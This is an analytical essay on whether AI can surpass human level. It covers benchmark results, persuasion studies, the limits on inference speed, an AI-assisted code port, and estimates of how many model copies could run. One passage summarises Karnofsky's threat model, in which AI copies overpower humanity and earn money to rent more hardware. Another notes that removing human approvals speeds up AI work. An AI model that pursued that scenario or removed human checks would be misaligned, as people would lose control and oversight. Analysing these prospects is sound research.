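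Alexander looks for an explanation of the slow crossings that is consistent with the similarity of brains. One possibility is that a machine's overall score averages very unequal skills. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person and doesn't get lost, but it copes badly with ice or animals on the road. Its accident rate could therefore stay between those of bad and good human drivers for years, even if it never drives like a person. Alexander thinks this is partly right, though he finds it odd that such averages fall within the human range so often.

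Alexander also considers the possibility, contrary to Yudkowsky's picture, that people differ from one another by more than mice differ from chimpanzees. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that improved by the same number of points each year would then spend most of its development within the human range. A less comfortable implication is that beyond a certain point it may be easy to add intelligence by adding more of the same ingredients, since evolution went from roughly the chimpanzee's level to Einstein's in a short time. Alexander offers this as speculation, and says that the chess and driving programs he knew of did not behave that way.

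The evidence that performance can rise above human level is clearer. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, 676 points above Carlsen's peak. Under the Elo system, a player with a lead of *d* points should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a 676-point lead that is 0.98, so the program should lose about two points in a hundred games. This figure is approximate because the two ratings come from lists of different players. Go programs also kept improving. A version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May.

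The rules of draughts limit how well anyone can play it. In 2007 researchers found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the start of the game, and no player can do better than that against a perfect opponent. The best people seem to have been close to this limit already, since the champion Marion Tinsley drew all six games of his last match against the program Chinook in 1994. The best chess players had much more room to improve, and machines surpassed them and kept getting better.

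### Two recent crossings

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48, or 13%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%.

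The first and last of these scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors, and the new set has 43 problems. An error in the answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure, so the early scores may be slightly too low, but correcting for this would not come close to closing the gap. OpenAI also funded the creation of FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of them were among those 20, which suggests that its success did not depend on having seen the answers.

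People have solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September. That score comes from the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and is the one to compare with other models' scores.

With a second harness, which preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI model had already improved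 greatly in the same way. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This presumably describes the second harness, since a model that used so few moves would score far above 62.7%.

A machine can now go from almost no marks to most of the available marks on a test in six to fourteen months, whereas chess took half a century. Part of the difference arises because people who design tests for AI systems choose tasks at which current systems fail, so scores start near zero and can only rise, while nobody chose chess for that reason. Neither test's results show both when machines passed the average person and when they passed the best, so we can't calculate a crossing time like those in the table. The test with a score of 97.6% also has almost no unsolved problems left, so it can't measure how much further the system could go.

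These scores also don't establish how AI systems will perform outside tests. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors expected AI systems to saturate existing benchmarks by 2028, but to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029 because of rare errors that are hard to eliminate. AI systems' success on FrontierMath fits the first forecast, though it came somewhat early, and doesn't resolve the second.

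### The case for a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general argument that nothing important lies above human level. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. A machine could therefore differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with paper and computers. If this is right, no machine will ever surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees, which would rule out what Bostrom called quality superintelligence.

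Chess gives Deutsch some support. Programs have found strategies that people had missed, but people could then understand and use them. Carlsen called the program AlphaZero his "hero", and commentators saw its style in his games, though he would still lose to it. Universality concerns what a mind can understand given unlimited time, and most contests have a time limit. On Deutsch's view, Einstein and a very ordinary physicist are both universal explainers, yet Einstein achieved vastly more, so being a universal explainer tells us little about performance. The six-step argument relies only on the differences in speed and memory that Deutsch allows.

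Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They argue that in many other tasks some error is unavoidable because the events involved are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. One example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest, where they make the same prediction.

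A standard way of scoring forecasts shows what irreducible error means. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate's chance of winning is *p*, and a forecaster puts it at *q*. The penalty is the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average penalty is then:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

When forecasts are scored by squared error, part of the average penalty comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every forecaster. Only the rest depends on skill. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21 and one who says 60% has a penalty of 0.22, so perfect skill would reduce the second forecaster's penalty by only about a twentieth.

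The phrase "everything anyone could know" is the weak point. A campaign manager with private polls can be more certain of the result than a newspaper reader, so the first part of the penalty is smaller for her. A machine that read every local newspaper in the country might have a similar advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that this extra reading adds little, and the formula cannot be used to check that assumption.

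Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is hard to test. Distinguishing the two forecasters above with reasonable confidence would require more than 300 independent questions of that kind, more than a single election season offers. And if a machine were ahead by 0.01, people could argue about whether that was "meaningful". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of this, saying it is unclear how much allowance to make for well-known human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

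### The prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on persuasion experiments involving 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people in Britain, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In the main studies, participants first rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

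Every group of human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

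| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of 1,154 online workers, from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The gap between an ordinary online worker and a coached champion was five points, and the AI systems were another four points ahead. No individual did better than the AI average of 13.9 points. The best estimate for an individual was 9.9, for a coached debater.

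In another study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

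These results do not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Agreeing with a policy statement is not an action and requires no sacrifice. Giving up to £1 to charity is an action with a cost, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A test of the prediction as worded would have to persuade people to do something plainly bad for them, such as handing their savings to a fraudster, and no ethics committee would approve a realistic version. The prediction also applies particularly to teams with simple tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested individuals who could not paste in prepared text or even type while they waited for a reply.

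The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can do, an AI system should not have moved the same kind of audience one and a half times as far as champion debaters did. The limit may apply only where self-interest is at stake, because people resist harder there. That is plausible, but it is a different argument from the one about irreducible error and needs its own evidence.

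Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, since few tasks demand fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. But an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that speed can matter in conversation. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second and were more persuasive than even the best people. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of under two points either way. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

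## Speed

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI persuaders lost their lead over coached debaters when the AIs had to write at roughly human length and pace. Much of their advantage seems to have come from saying more in the same time. Step 2 of the argument is a similar claim about work in general: a machine with human skills could do far more than a person because it works faster. How much faster depends on the measure. Chips switch millions of times as fast as nerve cells, and models write at several times the speed of human thought, but on some tasks a model takes longer than a person.

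### Switches, tokens and finished tasks

A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. If machines thought faster than people by the same ratio, a machine could do a year's thinking in under a minute. A commenter on the online essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objects that people who discuss human-level AI often assume this speed without noticing. They imagine a system that is as much faster than a person as a computer is at arithmetic, which is a much stronger assumption than human-level skill.

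A model that writes 50 tokens a second uses at least 20 million of its chip's clock cycles on each token, so one cycle contributes only a tiny part of a thought. A brain makes up for its slow cells by using billions of them at once. Epoch AI cites an estimate, which it calls highly uncertain, that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the same figure for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If that estimate is right, an H100 and a brain do about the same amount of calculation per second, even though the chip switches far faster than brain cells do.

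Tokens per second are closer to what people mean by thinking speed. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, two leading models, Astra and Opus 5, write 54 and 52 tokens a second at their highest reasoning settings. On Epoch AI's assumption, both write about six times as fast as a person thinks.

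A model that generates tokens faster than a person thinks can still take longer to finish a job if it needs more tokens. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour. By the same reckoning, a person's thinking in an hour amounts to about 30,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a model generating tokens in sequence would take 33 minutes to produce 100,000, an hour to produce 180,000, and 5.6 hours to produce 1 million.

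The table applies this calculation to other speeds, assuming each model needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did. The speed for GPT-5.6 Terra comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times its normal speed. mlechner's personal newsletter *The Economics of LLM Inference* reports that OpenAI offers one of its coding models at 1,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras.

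| Model | Tokens a second | Speed relative to human thought | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Time to write 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 6 times | 32 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 104 | 12 times | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode (at most) | 130 | 15 times | 13 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| OpenAI coding model on Cerebras hardware | 1,000 | 118 times | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |

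These times are rough estimates because they exclude any wait for a program to run and the number of tokens depends heavily on the task. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

The times also exclude the time spent reading. A model can read a document much faster than it can write one, because the whole text is available at the start and the chips can process many tokens at once. Long documents still cause a delay before the first word of the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that this delay grew almost in proportion to the text's length for two Claude models, and faster than that for two GPT-5.6 models.

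Claims about future AI speed often leave the measure unstated. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei defines powerful AI partly by its ability to absorb information and generate actions at "roughly 10–100x human speed". Later, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence supposes that they take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. He does not explain how the three figures fit together. The 1,000-token service already produces tokens at more than a hundred times human speed, but if it used as many tokens as GPT-5, it would finish a task that takes a person an hour only 3.6 to 36 times as fast. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software a system works with, may limit its speed.

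### What limits the speed of one copy

An operator can make a model write faster by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. The model writes tokens one at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each one.

Llama 3 70B, a model published by Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so fetching all the weights would take it about 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes only about 0.14 milliseconds. (A single H100 can't hold the whole model at this precision, but the comparison shows where the time goes.)

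Since the chip spends nearly all its time fetching, the operator can use each fetch to write one token for each of many users. The number of requests that share a fetch is the batch size. In Erdil's simplest case, about 300 users can share a fetch without slowing one another down. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users slows everyone's tokens and saves the operator nothing more per token.

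Spreading the weights over several chips shortens the fetch, because each chip reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer of the network, and they cannot continue until the results arrive. Erdil's approximation for the time per token is:

*t* = 8*Lh*(√*n* − 1) + *W*/(*nB*)

*L* is the number of layers, *h* is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, *n* is the number of chips, *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, and *B* is the number of bytes each chip can read per second. The number 8 reflects four exchanges per layer, each of which sends results around a ring of chips twice. The first term grows with the number of chips, while the second shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and a message time of one microsecond, the formula gives:

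| Chips | Fetching weights (ms) | Communication (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The model is fastest on 26 chips, and adding more makes it slower even if money is no object.

Larger models are slower. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large generates text half as fast. Google researchers measured 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, which fits the rule well. Speed also rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling it through faster memory alone requires eight times the bandwidth. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token.

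Engineers can partly avoid the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token. If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted and the small model drafts five at a time, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. Speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model without changing the quality of its output. Erdil's fuller calculation, which includes this technique, gives a maximum of 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion weights) and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only part of its network for each token.

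These maximums are for H100s, which Erdil assumes sit in groups of eight. They show why a company can't make one copy run a thousand times faster by buying a thousand times as many chips. The maximums aren't permanent, because newer machines closely connect more chips (a 2026 calculation by Epoch AI uses racks of 72) and specialised hardware can store the weights in faster memory next to the processors.

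Operators usually run models well below the maximum speed because higher speeds cost more. Smaller batches give each user tokens faster but spread the cost of each fetch over fewer users. Erdil estimates that the most attractive balance of speed and price for Llama 3.1 405B is 61 tokens a second, half the maximum. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6, customers paid up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

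Customers also had little use for speed until recently. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the web summary of Erdil's paper, 10 tokens a second was good enough a few years ago because it matched human reading speed. Users have much more reason to pay for speed when an agent writes a million tokens before anyone looks at the result.

### When part of the work cannot go faster

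Even a very fast model may have to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a person's approval. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a whole project. If a fraction *f* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 90 spent on work that an AI system can do 50 times as fast and 10 spent waiting for experiments or people. With the AI system, the work takes 1.8 days and the waiting still takes 10, so the project takes 11.8 days and is about 8.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast system would need the 10 days of waiting, so faster thinking could make this project at most ten times as fast.

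The law assumes that the slow part stays the same, but a fast worker may be able to reorganise it. A laboratory could run its experiments side by side instead of one after another, or replace some of them with calculations. It could also drop human approvals. If approvals took up five of the ten days of waiting, dropping them would shorten the project by 5% for people, from 100 days to 95, and by about 42% for the AI system, from 11.8 days to 6.8. A company therefore gains proportionally more from removing human checks as its AI system gets faster.

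### Short and long time budgets

The time allowed also affects whether the machine or the person does better. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven tasks in machine-learning research. One task was to speed up a small program that runs on an AI chip. Each participant started with a working solution, a machine with one to six H100s, and a way to score improvements. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and tested agents built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

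With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Scores for the longest time budgets are the best result from separate attempts, so the 32-hour score does not come from one person working for 32 hours.

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and both models found a faster version of the chip program than any of the nine experts who tried. Making many quick attempts is a good strategy when a program can score each one immediately. The experts gained more from additional hours, which suggests they were better at building on what they had learned.

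Those models are now old. METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to hours, so later models can clearly complete much longer tasks. The point at which people overtake the agents has probably moved well beyond eight hours, but time horizons don't show how far, because they measure whether a model finishes a task, not how its score improves with each additional hour.

### The port of Bun

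*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large software project from May 2026, in which Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

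Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns in the code, and had it write a guide. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of the model wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. About 64 copies were running at the peak. Early on, some ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work, so he restricted the commands they could use.

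The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors, which stop code from building, took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to pass its tests and cleaning up the code. Testing also had delays that faster writing could not remove. Some tests took more than a minute, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

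Going from a year to 11 days is a 33-fold saving in calendar time, but this doesn't mean that each copy worked 33 times as fast as an engineer. The copies wrote 690 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy would have needed about 3,800 hours to write them, compared with about 6,000 working hours for three engineers over a year. On that assumption, the 33-fold saving breaks down into three factors:

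- 1.6 from doing the work in fewer hours
- 4.4 from working day and night, all week
- 4.8 from having an average of about 15 copies writing at once instead of three engineers

Anthropic may have run the pre-release model at a different speed, which would change the first and last factors but not their product. The breakdown also counts only writing time and relies on Sumner's estimate of how long people would have taken. Even so, a large saving in calendar time can come mostly from running many copies for long hours, with each copy working only modestly faster than a person.

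The project was also unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the existing tests made more than a million checks that worked whatever language the code was written in. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version of Bun is in everyday use. Choosing what program to build, with no old version to copy and no tests to pass, might go much more slowly.

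### A fast dog and a slow genius

Speed cannot replace every missing ability. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The implied answer is no, because the extra speed would only produce more of the kind of thoughts dogs already have.

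Extra attempts help only if some of them can succeed. If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which was easy on RE-Bench because a program scored every solution.

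Step 1 assumes that the machine has a competent person's skills in the relevant work, so Vinge's dog objection applies only where that assumption fails and does not refute the argument against the human benchmark. The assumption failed, for example, when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Producing a thousand such designs overnight would mainly add to the staff's reading.

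A person who spends ten years on a problem gets better at it, whereas running a model ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged. Agents can keep notes and use them later, but notes may not replace the skill a person gains through practice. We therefore can't assume that a model running for the equivalent of ten human years will achieve what a person would in that time.

The first systems to match people at difficult work might be slower than people. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that computers could reach human intelligence but run fifty times slower for a few decades. The commenter also expects someone to spend enormous sums on training a human-level system long before it can run at a reasonable speed.

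Erdil's rule of thumb implies that a model with a hundred times as many weights would write about a tenth as fast, so 50 tokens a second would become 5, below the human rate of 8. Long reasoning could also make a system slow. If it needed 9 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, it would take fifty hours at today's usual speeds. Current models already work faster than that on many programming tasks, but they could still be slow at the hardest work they can do.

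Such slowness would give people more time to notice a mistake and intervene, but it is much less certain that it would last for decades. Epoch AI reports that leading companies' models have become smaller and cheaper since 2023, and a smaller model with the same skills runs faster on the same chips.

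## How many copies can be run

A system too slow to replace one engineer could still do the work of thousands if its operator ran enough copies. The number of copies an operator can run depends on how much hardware it has and how much each copy uses. Expressing their combined output as a number of people also requires deciding how much work counts as one person's.

### Why training costs far more than running

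Training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token of text as running it, because the computer also has to work out how to change every weight. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 60 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second continuously writes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so the arithmetic that trained the model could keep about 38,000 copies running for a year. This figure doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more arithmetic both to train and to run.

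The general formula is:

copy-years = *C* / (*r* × 31.5 million)

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, *r* is the number that one copy needs per second (FLOP/s), and 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. A copy-year is one copy running for one year. If training took four months, the same chips can do that much arithmetic every four months, so they could run three times as many copies at once as the formula gives.

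The formula treats arithmetic in training and in running models as interchangeable. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips do only 5% to 30% of their maximum arithmetic when they run models. Chips usually do a larger share of their maximum in training, so in practice the same chips would run fewer copies than the formula gives.

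### Karnofsky's 300 million

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI system could be run, as part of an argument that AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. It would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

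Both inputs are estimates based on Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing advanced AI will need by comparison with the brain and other biological quantities. Karnofsky departed from her central estimates to fit a system that arrives fairly early. He assumes that running the system takes a tenth of the computing in her central figure. He assumes that training it takes ten times the computing that she centrally estimates will be available in 2036, which is about the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of what training will require.

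The number of copy-years depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run a copy. If running a copy took 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central figure, and training still took 10^30 FLOP, the result would fall to about 30 million copy-years. Karnofsky says her central assumptions would give a higher count than his, which implies that her central estimate for training compute is above 10^31 FLOP.

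The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI doesn't give Grok 4's running compute alongside that number, but it estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. If Grok 4 needed the same and wrote 50 tokens a second, its training compute could run between 530,000 and 3.2 million copies for a year, far more than the 38,000 in the example above. Either Grok 4 needs more FLOP per token than GPT-5, in which case the range is too high, or its training went well beyond one pass through 20 trillion tokens.

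Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster of chips and then run millions of copies on the same cluster. If the copies are meant to build a better system, the company also needs those chips to train it, so it has to divide them between running the present model and developing the next one. Running 300 million copies for a year would also use as much computing as training the model did. According to a weekly review from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the research firm Gartner expects organisations to spend about $23 billion on running models in 2026 and $19 billion on training them, which would make it the first year in which running costs more.

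The number of copies could exceed the formula's estimate, because the copies can also run on hardware that wasn't used for training. The world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million. Karnofsky adds that copies able to do well-paid work could earn the money to rent more hardware.

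### Turning one company's hardware into workers

Karnofsky counted copies of an imagined system, while Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) started with OpenAI's actual chips. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, they asked how many human-equivalent workers the company could run on tasks that AI systems could already do.

The estimate starts with the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, calculated in two ways. The first method uses OpenAI's computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, of which some 44% was used to run models. After adjusting for chips running well below their peak arithmetic speed, this gives about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second method uses ChatGPT's traffic. Four billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and other companies' programs that call the model add about a quarter as much,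 bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute would use about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour workday. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million human workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one.

METR's timed software tasks suggest a lower number. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on them for each hour a person would need, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the same hardware could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Denain and colleagues combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees.

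An older approach divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, without counting tokens. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^25 FLOP a day is equivalent to only about 100,000 brains. The table lists these conversions along with Karnofsky's running cost.

| What counts as one person | People equivalent to OpenAI's hardware in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, an estimate for the brain | about 100,000 |
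| 10^14 FLOP/s, Karnofsky's assumption | about 1.2 million |
| 8 million tokens a day, the high figure from software tasks | 2.4 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day, the low figure from software tasks | 24 million |
| 240,000 tokens a day, the speed of human thought | 80 million |

The highest estimate is about 800 times the lowest, although the hardware is the same in every row. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 7 million as about 500 times the brain-based estimate of 100,000, but it is only 70 times as large.

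Working hours explain part of the gap. The two FLOP/s conversions assume minds that run around the clock, while the token conversions assume eight-hour days. Using eight-hour days for the brain-based figure would triple it to about 350,000. Most of the gap arises because GPT-5 would need only roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s to write at the speed of human thought, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the estimate for the brain. The brain-based conversion assumes that a machine must do as much arithmetic as a person to do the same work. GPT-5 already does some of a person's work with much less, so relying on the brain-based figure would have led to a much lower estimate of how many workers these chips could supply.

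The figure based on the brain may still be more accurate for work that current models can't do. If a system had to do as much arithmetic as a brain to match a person at everything, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could have run about as many copies of it as a medium-sized city has people. Nobody knows how much arithmetic such a system would need.

### The chips shipped through 2027

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a newer Epoch AI report published in October 2026, estimates how many agents could run at once worldwide on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

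The estimate starts with memory rather than arithmetic because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor) limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It uses projected shipments of this memory to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can serve.

Memory also limits how many agents fit on a chip. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Many agents can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the documents and messages in the agent's current task. A chip that could serve hundreds of people asking short questions may have room for far fewer agents with long histories.

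Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run the most capable models at once. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would put in as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees who each work about 40. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this figure as the upper bound.

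This conversion is cruder than the ones from 2025, because it counts an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of a person's work. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would write 4.3 million tokens a day, which would be equivalent to 18 workers if measured by the speed of human thought, but to between about half a worker and five workers if measured by the software tasks. On those terms, 33 to 171 million agents would be equivalent to between 18 million and 3 billion workers. Li and Bye point out that they compare only hours, and that agents can work much faster than people but vary in the quality of what they produce.

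The difference between these figures and the 7 million for OpenAI also doesn't measure two years' growth, because the 7 million covers one company's chips in 2025, while these figures cover everything that manufacturers are expected to ship over three years. Some of those chips may sit unused until there are data centres to house them.

Having the capacity to run the agents also doesn't guarantee that anyone will run them. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' annual revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand would have to grow faster than that, prices would have to fall, or much of the hardware would sit idle. A reader commented on the post that using current prices is a big assumption,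 since prices have been dropping by about half each quarter.

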